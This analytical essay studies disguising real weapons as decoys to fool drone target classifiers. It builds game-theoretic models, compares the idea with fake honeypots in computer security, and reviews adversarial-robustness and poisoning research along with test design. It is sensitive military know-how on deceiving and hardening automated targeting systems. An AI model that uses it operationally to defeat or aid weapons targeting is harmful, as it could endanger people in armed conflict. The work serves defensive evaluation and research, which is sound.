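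The officers describe an episode in which Russian bloggers noticed wooden interceptors and the wrong kind of generator only when they examined the footage after the strike. A real battery could imitate such a dummy by putting the wrong kind of generator next to its launcher, but this would protect it only if the enemy recognised dummies before attacking and spared them. An enemy who looks closely only after the strike would still target it as a Patriot. The officers attribute the late recognition partly to low-resolution video from cheap reconnaissance drones, so better cameras could make disguising real weapons as dummies more attractive.

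### Why combat evidence is so hard to read

Published American accounts of deception mostly describe the usual practice of making something false look real. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* defines physical deception as using decoys and false positions to make enemy analysts mistake a decoy for a legitimate target. In October 2026 the commander of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment presented concepts that all work this way, including ground robots that would carry decoy transmitters to suggest an attack in the wrong place, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors*.

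A 2019 commentary in the online journal War on the Rocks comes closer to proposing the reverse. Software that recognises fake signals needs genuine examples to learn the difference, and the commentary predicts that adversaries will make such examples scarce, for instance by adding the telltale flaws of computer-generated fakes to their real communications. Real traffic would then look fake, and the defender's collection of genuine examples would become less reliable. The commentary gives no example of anyone doing this.

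Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. He fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. His example is a false radio call in January 2025 that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker to check a trench. This was a human reaction, and he writes, "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result". He also hypothesizes that a system trained on confirmed examples would correctly label a fake whose signature it has learned, an ability that antisimulation would exploit.

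Human operators make it hard to tell what effect the software had. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that every drone in the war still needed at least one operator. If a drone flies past a striped truck, the software may have rejected the truck, but the operator may also have preferred another target or lost the video link, or the drone's battery may have run low. A strike on the truck is just as ambiguous, since the operator may have spotted it without the software's help.

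The armies also have little reason to publish the evidence. An army whose disguise works would want to keep using it, and its opponent may not notice the failure, because ignored trucks, unlike successful drone strikes, usually leave no video. Outsiders would need a record of what the software detected and how it labeled the object, and later proof that the object was real. The army operating the drones could collect this evidence only if the drones kept their rejected detections.

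## When it pays to make a real weapon look like a decoy

The record from Ukraine does not show whether anyone has benefited from making a weapon look like a decoy, but a simple game can show when an army would have a reason to try. One player, the owner, has real weapons and decoys. The other, the striker, uses a classifier to tell them apart and chooses what to hit. The numbers in the game are invented for illustration. They suggest that the classifier's decoy class can lose all its value to the striker once the owner responds by disguising weapons as decoys, unless the striker can recognise a good share of the disguised weapons.

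### How many weapons can hide

A share p of the objects are real weapons, and the rest are decoys. Each strike costs the striker c and destroys its target, and destroying a real weapon is worth V to him. The owner loses L for each real weapon destroyed and pays k for each one he disguises as a decoy. The striker always hits undisguised weapons, but at first he cannot tell disguised weapons from decoys.

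Let q be the share of real weapons that the owner disguises. The decoy-like objects then consist of pq disguised weapons and 1 − p decoys. If the striker hits them all, he gains V − c on each weapon and wastes c on each decoy, so he breaks even when

pq(V − c) = (1 − p)c, which gives q = (1 − p)c / (p(V − c)).

With p = 1/4, V = 5 and c = 1,

q = (0.75 × 1) / (0.25 × 4) = 0.75.

The owner can therefore disguise up to three quarters of his weapons before decoy-like objects become worth striking. At that point, one in five decoy-like objects is real, which equals the ratio c/V. The share he can hide rises with the number of decoys, from a quarter of his weapons with one decoy per weapon to all of them with four.

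On the owner's side, an undisguised weapon costs him L, because the striker always hits it. A disguised weapon costs him k, plus L multiplied by the rate s at which the striker hits decoy-like objects. The two costs are equal when

k + sL = L, which gives s = 1 − k/L.

If L = 5 and k = 1, then s = 0.8, so the striker has to hit four out of five decoy-like objects to remove the owner's gain from disguising a weapon.

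### What the decoy class is worth afterwards

| Situation | Striker's yield per object |
| --- | --- |
| He strikes everything | 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25 |
| He rejects every decoy, and no weapon is disguised | 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1.00 |
| He has the same classifier, and the owner disguises 75% of his weapons | 0.25 × 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 0.25 |

Perfect rejection of decoys quadruples the striker's yield, but the owner cancels the whole gain by disguising real weapons as decoys. This holds for any numbers with pV ≥ c. At the break-even point, the striker does equally well whether he hits the decoy-like objects or leaves them alone. If he hits them, he is striking everything, which yields pV − c no matter which weapons are disguised.

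The pair q = 0.75 and s = 0.8 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing his own choice alone. The owner's weapons are no safer on balance, since his loss per weapon is 5 with or without a disguise. But his decoys absorb fire again, because the striker now hits 80 percent of them.

A striker who adapts slowly does worse than this. If he keeps ignoring every decoy-like object while the owner disguises 90 percent of the weapons, the striker's yield falls to 0.10, and he would do better without a decoy class. Meanwhile, each disguise saves the owner L − k = 4. The owner probably gains most from this kind of deception before the striker notices it.

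Either player can also do better by committing to a strategy in advance, if the other believes the commitment. If the striker promises to hit slightly more than 80 percent of decoy-like objects, the owner has no reason to disguise anything, and the striker's yield is about 1.00 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40. The promise is hard to keep because every strike on a decoy-like object would then destroy only a decoy. A random second look would also deter the owner and might cost much less than a strike.

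The owner can keep the disguised share just below 75 percent and make sure the striker knows it. The striker then leaves the decoy-like objects alone, and the average cost per weapon falls from 5 to about 2. This takes discipline, because the crews without disguises would be certain to lose their weapons and would presumably want disguises too.

### Recognising some of the disguises

So far the striker has had no means of telling a disguised weapon from a decoy. Suppose instead that he recognises a disguised weapon with probability d, hits those he recognises and ignores the rest. A disguised weapon then costs the owner k + dL, and disguise stops paying when

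d + k/L ≥ 1.

With k/L = 0.2, the striker needs to recognise 80 percent of disguised weapons. If k/L were 0.6, recognising 40 percent would be enough.

A real detector would also flag some decoys by mistake. If it does so at a rate f, flagged objects become worth striking when the disguised share reaches

q = (f/d) × (1 − p)c / (p(V − c)).

The table shows where the game settles for several detectors, with the other numbers unchanged.

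| Disguised weapons flagged | Decoys flagged by mistake | Weapons disguised | Striker's yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 75% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 80% or more | None | 0% | 1.00 |

With the 60 percent detector, the owner disguises all his weapons because the chance of recognition is too low to deter him, but the striker still does better than with no detector. With the 90 percent detector, the owner still disguises some weapons, even though disguise should not be worthwhile under the rule above. If he disguised none, every flagged object would be a decoy, so the striker would stop hitting flagged objects and disguise would become worthwhile again.

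### A gun that cannot fire

For a gun, k probably consists more of lost readiness than of canvas and paint, since a gun posing as a dummy cannot fire. Suppose a gun has 20 useful days left and a strike would eliminate all of them. Disguising it for 4 days gives k/L = 0.2. Disguising it for 16 days raises the ratio to 0.8, and the striker then only has to recognise one disguised gun in five to cancel the benefit. A gun disguised for all 20 days is as useless during that time as a destroyed one, though the owner still has it afterwards.

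The Munassib guns lost a day of firing. For a warhead under a cover, k/L is close to zero, so a defender would have to recognise or hit nearly every covered warhead. Parked aircraft and launchers waiting for missiles also lose little by looking fake. If armies adopt this deception, they seem most likely to start with idle equipment.

Silence also benefits the striker. If he values a silent gun at 1, the same as it costs the owner, the equilibrium in which 75 percent of weapons are disguised gives him an extra

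0.25 × 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.19 per object.

His total yield is then 0.44 instead of 0.25, so the decoy class has kept some of its value by frightening guns into silence.

Some weapons must operate continuously. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) build this kind of limit into a model of computer networks in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*. They object that most earlier models let every machine change its behaviour freely, even though ordinary machines have work to do. In their model, only the decoy machines can vary how active they look, while the ordinary ones look active at a fixed rate.

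A similar limit in the disguise game would help both players. If the owner can take only 40 percent of his weapons off duty, he will disguise too few to make decoy-like objects worth striking. The disguised weapons are safe, though disguising each one lowers the owner's payoff by 1, and the striker still gets a payoff of 0.60 from the others.

### Computers that pretend to be traps

The closest case researchers have studied comes from computer security. A honeypot is a decoy computer that does no useful work and records what intruders do to it. Skilled intruders try to avoid honeypots, because an attack on one reveals their methods and seldom spreads to other machines. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) therefore proposed "fake honeypots", which are ordinary computers made to look like honeypots. To create one, an administrator could leave traces of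 known monitoring tools, delay some responses and move most of the normal files elsewhere.

Their model asks when an intruder should give up on a machine and start again on another one chosen at random. In their example, he needs 1 minute to examine a typical machine and 30 to break into it. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this one is a honeypot, and a honeypot is worth only 20 percent as much to him as a normal machine. Being observed also costs him a little future time, at a rate of 0.03. He should give up if the time he still needs is more than

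(1 + 30) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 18 minutes.

The signs of a honeypot therefore have to convince him within about the first 13 of the 31 minutes. (The paper suggests that 60 percent of the way through the attack would be early enough, but its own inequality implies about 40 percent.)

An intruder might also test whether an apparent honeypot is a fake one. If 10 percent of machines are fake honeypots, Rowe and colleagues calculate that even a perfectly accurate test is worth running only if it takes less than 0.43 minutes, which they consider unlikely. They expect testing to become worthwhile if the share reaches 50 percent. An earlier version, *Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Duong and Custy, 2006), similarly concluded that the trick would fail if widespread but could work if defenders used it occasionally on critical systems.

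This agrees with the disguise game, in which disguised weapons are safe as long as they are a small enough minority of the decoy-like objects. The 2007 paper adds that the defender would still benefit if fake honeypots became so common that intruders ignored the warning signs, because real honeypots would then catch more intruders. Decoys likewise become more useful when the striker resumes hitting decoy-like objects.

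Rowe and colleagues also recommend designing the disguise so that quick tests suggest a honeypot and only slow, resource-intensive tests reveal the real system. An army could apply this to a tank by making its outline and surface look like a decoy's to a passing drone, and accepting that a long look with a better sensor would reveal the engine.

### Tests on people and intruders

The experiments support the idea much less strongly than the model does. In one, Rowe and colleagues showed 14 computer-science students and staff 12 pairs of short technical texts, each pair containing a real text and one in which software had rearranged phrases, and asked which was real. The subjects chose correctly 64.3 percent of the time, clearly better than chance. On four pairs of file listings, they scored 53.6 percent, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers concluded that even subtle clues could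 make an intruder suspicious, particularly since intruders should be more wary than students.

That seems plausible, but the subjects knew that one item in every pair was false. An intruder, or an analyst looking at drone images, usually has no such warning. The test also measured only whether people notice something odd, not whether they would then walk away.

The other experiment involved real intruders. For 46 weeks, Rowe and colleagues counted alerts on two machines connected to the internet without a firewall, and gradually added signs that the machines were honeypots. Attacks generally became fewer and less varied. The signs may have scared intruders away, but new machines may simply attract more attention in their first weeks. The fall was steepest in the first six weeks, when the team was still setting up the machines. Interruptions in the connection seemed to provoke more attacks.

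The machines were also real honeypots, so the experiment did not test a working server disguised as a honeypot. A better test would have compared similar machines with and without the signs over the same period. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

*WiP* (2024), an overview of layered deception in computer networks, describes two-sided deception, in which the defender makes honeypots look more real and real machines look less real. It cites a game by Píbil and others in which an attacker can see the features of two machines and the defender can change one feature at a cost. When the features cost the same to change, deception gives the defender a small advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes an extension in which the attacker can first probe a machine, though the probe is sometimes wrong. Both results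 assume rational players, so they don't show how often a person would fall for either disguise.

Making decoys look like tanks can interfere with making tanks look like decoys. An army wants the two to overlap in appearance. If its decoys become very realistic while its tanks look like last year's crude decoys, the two have only swapped appearances, and the striker can learn to tell them apart again.

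### When a label stops meaning anything

In a signalling game, one player knows something the other does not and sends a message about it, and the other player acts on the message. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) applies this model to honeypots. The defender can describe each machine, truthfully or not, as normal or as a honeypot, and neither description itself reduces the defender's payoff. The intruder sees the description and decides whether to attack.

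The game has no equilibrium in which the defender always describes the machines truthfully, because the intruder would then attack exactly the machines the defender wants to protect. In the equilibria reported, the defender describes both kinds of machine the same way, and the intruder ignores the description and acts on what he knows about the network as a whole. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (2017) points out that always lying and always telling the truth are equivalent in such a game, because an intruder who knows that every label is false can reverse it.

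With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, the intruder gains 15 by attacking a normal machine and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. He attacks everything if the share of normal machines exceeds

22 / (15 + 22) ≈ 59 percent,

and otherwise attacks nothing. The defender's result therefore changes abruptly at that point, where a few more honeypots can protect the whole network.

In the next version of the model, deception can leak. The intruder sees evidence of deception 80 percent of the time when the defender lies about a machine, but also 50 percent of the time when the defender describes it truthfully. When half the machines are normal, these leaks cut the defender's expected payoff from 0.5 to about −2, because the intruder no longer stays away from every machine. When about 60 to 70 percent are normal, however, both players gain from the leaks, because the intruder spares some machines instead of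 attacking them all.

In the disguise game, too, better detection can unexpectedly help both sides. Adding the detector that recognises 60 percent of disguised weapons raises the striker's yield from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers the owner's cost per weapon from 5 to 4. The owner benefits because the striker now has a reason to leave unflagged objects alone, and some of them are real weapons.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, analyze the middle range more fully. In their model, the defender can make a working system look inactive, like a honeypot, or make a honeypot look busy. In one example, 28 percent of systems are honeypots, and the intruder detects 90 percent of disguises with a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. The defender's best strategy is then to make only about 9 percent of working systems look inactive,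 but about 53 percent of honeypots look busy.

They also compare detectors of equal quality, measured by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Detectors that catch more lies at the price of more false alarms encourage more honesty, while their numerical results suggest that the intruder does best when his two error rates are equal. Three detectors with a difference of 60 points give a similar pattern in the disguise game:

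| Disguised weapons flagged | Decoys flagged by mistake | Striker's yield if k = 1 | Striker's yield if k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Equal error rates are best when a disguise costs 1. When it costs 2, a weaker threat deters the owner, and the striker does better with fewer false alarms. Pawlick and colleagues assume that deception costs the defender almost nothing, so their results do not show this effect. A designer choosing the setting for a target classifier would want at least a rough estimate of k.

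The most direct challenge to fake honeypots is *Do You Really Need to Disguise Normal Servers as Honeypots?* (Lee, 2022), which compares three games with different levels of deception. It finds that defenders do better with honeypots than without them, but that disguising ordinary servers as honeypots brings no further reward and can make those servers more expensive to maintain. In the disguise game, disguising weapons also brings no benefit once the striker has adapted, because the owner then loses L for every weapon, disguised or not. Disguise does help while the striker still ignores decoy-like objects, or if the owner can keep disguises rare.

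### Where weapons differ from computers

Looking like a decoy protects a weapon much less than looking like a honeypot protects a computer, because attacking a decoy only wastes ammunition, while attacking a honeypot harms the intruder. With Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, the intruder attacks only if more than 59 percent of the machines are normal, whereas the striker in the disguise game attacks decoy-like objects once 20 percent of them are real.

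Cheap drones lower that figure further. If a $6,000 drone can destroy a gun worth $600,000 to the striker, c/V is 1 percent. With three decoys for each gun, the owner can then disguise only about 3 percent of his guns before all the decoy-like objects are worth striking. When drones or operators are scarce, however, c is higher than the drone's price. A striker with ten drones and twelve undisguised guns in range would have to pass up one of those guns to strike a decoy-like object, so he would leave the decoy-like objects alone whatever the drones cost. Disguising weapons as decoys should therefore work best against an enemy who is short of means to strike.

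Intruders can also easily move on to another computer. Rowe and colleagues assume that most of them consider one computer about as good as another, and the internet has an enormous number of them. But a commander who has to silence the battery shelling his troops can't attack some other gun instead. If the target is valuable enough, he may strike it even when he thinks it is probably fake.

A server disguised as a honeypot can keep serving its users, perhaps a little more slowly, but a gun disguised as a decoy has to stop firing. Rowe and colleagues suggest that rumours of fake honeypots could alone drive some intruders away, whereas a rumour that some apparent decoys are real guns would more likely attract fire to the decoys. If the striker believed it and hit everything, his yield would drop from 1.00 to 0.25, even though the owner hadn't disguised any guns.

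The comparison may hold best for automated attacks. Rowe and colleagues note that people build automated attack tools by testing them manually, so a defender who fools the programmer during testing may fool the tool every time someone uses it. A target classifier has a similar weakness because it applies what it learned in training to every object. An owner who finds one disguise that works can use it on many weapons until someone retrains or overrules the classifier.

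## Training and testing a classifier against disguised targets

If a classifier's owner finds a disguise that fools it, the obvious response is to retrain it. More pictures of ordinary tanks won't help much, because the classifier has to learn what disguised tanks look like. Nobody appears to have published a test of such training on real tanks disguised as decoys. The evidence comes from experiments on photographs and radar images, and some of the defences below are supported only by argument.

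### Disguised tanks in the training set

A designer can cover real tanks with canvas, let their engines cool, copy the flaws of the enemy's dummies onto them and label the resulting pictures "tank". Training on these pictures should make the classifier less likely to treat those features as proof of a decoy. RAND's experiment with radar reflectors is mildly encouraging, because retraining on vehicles with reflectors recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

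Adding a few disguised tanks to the training set may not change how the classifier labels them, however. In the earlier three-cue example, 57.6 percent of decoys show none of the cues, compared with 30.4 percent of tanks when 30 percent of the tanks are fully disguised. A classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and decoys to pick the likelier label would still label a vehicle with no cues a decoy. That label changes only when more than about 57 percent of the tanks in the training set are disguised. If rejecting a tank counts as two errors, however, 30 percent is enough, because 2 × 0.304 = 0.608, which exceeds 0.576.

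Once the label changes, the classifier accepts every decoy without cues as a tank, and it can reject at most the other 42.4 percent. More training does not solve this, since the disguised tanks and those decoys look the same to the sensor. In general, let o be the overlap between the two groups, which is the sum, over all possible appearances, of the smaller of the two groups' probabilities. For any classifier,

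share of decoys rejected − share of disguised tanks rejected ≤ 1 − o.

With an overlap of 0.576, a classifier that rejects 90 percent of decoys must also reject at least 47.6 percent of the fully disguised tanks. New labels can't reduce this overlap, although a better sensor can.

The designer also has to guess which disguises will be used and pay for images of them, some of which could be simulated. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, train radar classifiers largely on images computed from 3D models because measured images are expensive to collect. They warn that the simulated images do not match measured ones perfectly. The mismatch could be worse for canvas and netting than for bare armour, though they did not test this.

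### Training against a simulated opponent

Adversarial training automates the search for disguises. At each step, a program looks for the alteration that comes closest to getting a real target rejected, then adjusts the classifier to resist it. Let

R(x′) = s_D(x′) − max s_k(x′) over k = 1, …, K,

which is positive when the classifier labels the object a decoy. With θ for the classifier's adjustable settings, the designer's problem is:

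minimize over θ: average over real targets of [max over x′ in F(x) of φ(R(x′))] + λ × average over decoys of φ(−R(x)).

Here φ is a penalty that increases with its argument. The inner maximization models the adversary by finding the allowed alterations that raise each real target's reject score furthest above its target scores. The outer minimization then adjusts the classifier to reduce that gap. The last term keeps the classifier from minimizing the loss by never rejecting anything, and λ sets how much decoy rejection matters. A further term, not shown, would train the classifier to distinguish tanks from trucks.

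The difficult part is F(x), the set of appearances a crew can give a tank. Researchers usually replace it with the set of small changes to each pixel, because a program can search those efficiently. A classifier trained this way may therefore learn to resist changes that no crew would make but still be fooled by a tank covered in canvas.

In 2020, Shao and colleagues published an early defence of this kind alongside the attack on OpenMax described earlier. They trained their network on altered images and gave it two side tasks, rebuilding the clean image and estimating how far the image had been rotated. They hoped these tasks would make it learn more about each object than it needed to name it. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.79 under the single-step attack, but reached only 0.71 under a five-step attack. Neither attack tested the case where the attacker wants a rejection.

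Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) ran that test on several defences in *HALO*, using CIFAR-10 as the known images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range. The table gives AUROC before and after an attack that alters only the known images to get them rejected.

| Method | Attacked in training | Unknown: CIFAR-100 | Unknown: house numbers |
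| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | Nothing | 0.91 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| ATOM | Unknown images | 0.91 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.26 |
| TRADES | Known images | 0.72 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 0.65 |
| ALOE | Both | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.55 |
| HALO | Both | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.95 → 0.81 |

ATOM is the closest of these to a classifier with a decoy class, because it has an extra category trained on examples of things to reject. Its designers trained it to resist unknown objects altered to pass for known ones, but it still failed almost completely when known objects were altered to pass for unknown ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show why with a toy problem in which two-dimensional points belong to either two known categories or a group of outliers. A network trained on attacked outliers resisted only attacks on outliers, and one trained on attacked known points resisted only attacks on known points.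 Training a classifier solely against better decoys should therefore give little protection against disguised tanks.

HALO trains against both attacks and adds a term meant to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Its AUROC on unaltered images is still 8 points lower than ATOM's when the unknown images come from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10. This is probably the more relevant comparison, since a good decoy resembles a tank. A designer who cares mostly about disguised tanks could weight that half of the training more heavily, but when Lyons Keenan and colleagues did this, average AUROC under the attack rose by less than half a point. They also retested the defence in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), a successor to the one by Shao and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.52, close to chance.

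### Robust detection without retraining

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so some researchers try to protect a finished network instead. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) make 25 noisy copies of each image and score each copy for familiarity. Their method, ROSS, takes the median score and adds a bonus if the score is fairly high and the copies agree. A small, carefully calculated change to the image should matter less because the random noise partly masks it.

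Against attacks that make known images look unknown, the best version of ROSS reached an AUROC of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, compared with 0.36 for the same detector without ROSS. But a threshold low enough to keep 95 percent of the attacked known images would also let in 84 percent of the unknown ones. HALO averaged about 0.78 on the same six collections of unknown images at the same limit, so retraining seems worthwhile. With CIFAR-100 as the known images, no version of ROSS exceeded 0.44, which means that attacked known images usually looked less familiar than unknown ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues had similar trouble with larger collections, and none of the methods they tried exceeded 0.50 on CIFAR-100 when the attacker altered both known and unknown images.

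Adding noise makes ROSS more robust to attack but worse at detection. In one version, the lowest noise setting gave an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack and 0.45 under the strongest one. The highest setting gave 0.59 and 0.56; the attack had little effect because the detector was already close to chance. Stoica and colleagues suggest adversarially trained defences such as ALOE or ATOM for stronger attacks, but the HALO results make ATOM a poor choice against disguised tanks.

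Some defences do much better on simple images. *RODEO* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.95 on handwritten digits and 0.87 on small pictures of clothing under a 1,000-step attack. The clothing results range from 0.98 for trousers to 0.71 for shirts, which look much like the pullovers and coats in the same collection. The defence in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gave a less consistent improvement. An attack cut AUROC from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. With four example images per category, the defence raised it to 0.76 on one collection but only to about 0.6 on the other two.

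In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) used a network that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, and flagged radar images for which the uncertainty was unusually high. The method caught over 80 percent of MSTAR images altered by attacks, such as extra radar reflectors on the vehicle, with a false alarm rate below 20 percent. It also marked where the suspicious reflectors were, which would help an analyst. However, if 1 vehicle in 100 carried such reflectors, rates of exactly 80 and 20 percent would produce 80 correct flags and 1,980 false ones among 10,000 vehicles, so only about 4 percent of the flags would be right.

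I expect adversarial training to help against patterns calculated for a particular network. A canvas cover changes a pixel's brightness by far more than 3 percent, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether the training would help against canvas.

### Cues that cost the crew something

A different defence is to choose cues that a crew can hide only by making the weapon less useful. This increases the penalty for the alteration in the adversary's problem without making the classifier more capable. No published experiment seems to have tested this, so the table below is inferred from how the equipment works.

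| Cue | What a real crew must do to look like a decoy | Cost to the crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outline and surface | Add canvas or a frame | Low |
| Known flaws of the dummies | Copy them | Low |
| Engine heat | Switch off or shield the engine | Slower to move |
| Movement | Stay in place | Cannot change position |
| Firing | Hold fire | Gun is useless meanwhile |
| Supply traffic | Hide deliveries or go without | Less fuel and ammunition |

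Seeing a cue that is hard to fake is usually stronger evidence that an object is real than not seeing it is evidence that the object is fake. Suppose a working gun fires in 60 percent of weeks, while a decoy's crew stages a convincing shot in 2 percent. Seeing a shot in a given week multiplies the odds that the gun is real by 0.6/0.02 = 30, while a silent week multiplies them by 0.4/0.98, or about 0.4. Four silent weeks would multiply the odds by about 0.03 if the weeks were independent, but a real gun's crew under orders to hold fire will be silent in all four.

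The owner still loses the use of a gun while it stays silent. The earlier gun had 20 useful days. If the classifier waits for 12 silent days instead of 4 before dismissing such a gun, the disguise stops being worthwhile once the striker recognises 40 percent of disguised guns, rather than 80 percent. The longer wait requires long observation, which a drone passing once can't provide. The method also does little against equipment that would be idle anyway.

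Adding movement to the training data may not be enough. Tamang and colleagues describe how models trained to minimize their average error often rely on features that happen to correlate with a label but have no stable connection to it. If every decoy in the training set is wrinkled, a network may learn to identify decoys by wrinkles instead of movement. The designer could put the same canvas, paint and markings on tanks and decoys so that these cues no longer predict the label. The classifier would then reject fewer ordinary decoys, and would miss many that it could have correctly rejected from one picture.

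### More evidence to dismiss than to watch

A classifier can have an output between "target" and "decoy" that keeps an object under watch. Let M be the cost of dismissing a real weapon and w the cost of watching an object. Dismissal makes sense only if

P(real | x) × M < w.

With M = 5 and w = 0.1, the classifier should dismiss an object only if its chance of being real is below 2 percent. The original cue model would still dismiss a fully disguised tank, because it estimates only a 1 percent chance that the tank is real, and a stricter threshold doesn't help much when that estimate is wrong.

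A better rule also limits how far decoy-like evidence can lower the rating. Suppose the designer thinks that a share e of real weapons may look exactly like decoys. Then for any appearance x,

p(x | real) ≥ e × p(x | decoy),

so the likelihood ratio can never fall below e. If e is 5 percent and half of the objects are real, the rating can't fall below 0.05/1.05 = 4.8 percent, and the object stays under watch however fake it looks. If only a quarter of the objects are real, the lowest possible rating is 1.6 percent, and the classifier may dismiss the most decoy-like objects. That is reasonable, because watching everything is a poor use of effort when most of it is fake. To dismiss objects in the first case, the designer would need a cue that the disguise cannot reproduce, such as seeing that a tank has no engine.

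The drawback is a longer list of objects to watch, which an opponent can lengthen further by building more decoys. But this approach spells out the trade-off between missing targets and watching decoys, which common ways of setting a threshold do not. Flynn and colleagues, for example, choose the threshold that maximizes the share of confusers rejected minus the share of real targets rejected. Suppose one threshold rejects 95 percent of confusers and 15 percent of targets, and another rejects 80 and 5 percent. Their rule picks the first, by 80 points to 75. But if confusers and targets are equally common and rejecting a target is five times as bad as accepting a confuser, the first has a weighted error of 0.05 + 5 × 0.15 = 0.80 and the second only 0.20 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.45.

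The threshold also needs regular checks. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) warns that a threshold between known and unknown radar targets becomes less accurate as the detector meets more kinds of unknown target. An opponent who keeps changing his decoys would probably speed up this loss of accuracy.

### Where the decoy pictures come from

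None of these defences removes the enemy's influence over pictures of his own decoys. The designer can at least record where and when each picture was taken, and whether the enemy could have arranged the scene. Decoys that the designer's own side builds, or captures and takes apart, are safer training examples than dummies the enemy has left in the open, but there are fewer of them and they may be out of date.

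A planted mark should be common on decoys and almost absent from real vehicles. One way to check for such a cue is to edit it out of decoy pictures and into tank pictures, then count how many labels change. Another is to train the classifier on decoys from one region and test it on decoys from a different one. If rejection drops sharply, the classifier may have learned a local mark or background. But a cue can be confined to decoys without having been planted, like the seam on an inflatable tank. It is perhaps more important to find out whether a tank crew could easily copy the cue, because that would make it dangerous whether or not anyone planted it.

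Labelling can make a dataset unrepresentative even without an opponent. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting collection whose makers throw out illegible characters, although people write them. Analysts who discard every vehicle they can't confidently call real or fake would similarly remove the examples most like a disguised tank.

A classifier that learns from its own verdicts is probably the riskiest arrangement. Once it has labelled a disguised tank a decoy, the picture becomes a training example that helps it reject the next one. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors that build up a store of examples as they work. Without a check on new entries, more than 90 percent of the stored examples did not belong there. A check called WARDEN kept that share below 1 percent, even when an adversary moved unfamiliar objects closer to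 familiar ones. But as the imitation improved, the share of unfamiliar objects the detector caught fell from 62 percent to 0.4 percent. Clean data are therefore useful but don't solve the problem of unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones.

### A test with real vehicles

Flynn and colleagues offer a good starting point for a test. They divide vehicles into mission targets, confusers used in training and confusers that appear only in the test, and they measure how often the classifier labels a mission target as a confuser. Their mission targets are not disguised, so a test of antisimulation would add real vehicles that a red team has altered.

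The main measure should be

real targets labelled as decoys / real targets detected.

Invented results for 200 passes over plain vehicles and 200 over disguised ones show why testers should report it separately from ordinary misses.

| Outcome | Plain vehicles | Disguised vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not detected | 10 | 20 |
| Labelled a decoy | 4 | 63 |
| Rejected for low scores | 6 | 18 |
| Named as the wrong target | 20 | 27 |
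| Named correctly | 160 | 72 |

The detection rate falls only from 95 to 90 percent, but the share of detected vehicles labelled as decoys rises from 2 to 35 percent. The undisguised vehicles are needed as a control because some real vehicles look like decoys even without a disguise.

Testers should measure these figures at the threshold the system will use in service, because AUROC alone can hide a large change. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a stronger attack doubled the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate but lowered AUROC by less than 7 percent. Testers should also report decoy rejection and false alarms on clutter in the same table, because a classifier that never rejects anything would get a perfect 0 percent on the main measure while treating every decoy and piece of clutter as a target.

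The red team needs a stated budget, such as 20 working hours and a fixed sum per vehicle. The disguised vehicle should still be able to drive and fire within a set time. Testing should cover several budgets to show how quickly the classifier fails as the effort grows. The red team, not the developers, should choose the disguises. Otherwise, the test may repeat the weakness of the missile-defence trials, whose decoys were easy to tell from the mock warhead.

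The team should also know about the defence and be free to work around it, because a defence may fail once an attacker targets it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score that checks whether a network's answer survives small changes to the image. Against attacks that ignored the score, it separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.80 at a limit of 4/255. The paper did not test stronger attacks designed to beat the score, so it makes no claim of robustness. Stoica and colleagues did test an attack aimed at ROSS, and it did less damage than the standard one, but they ran it with 5 noisy copies instead of 25 and at half the largest pixel limit.

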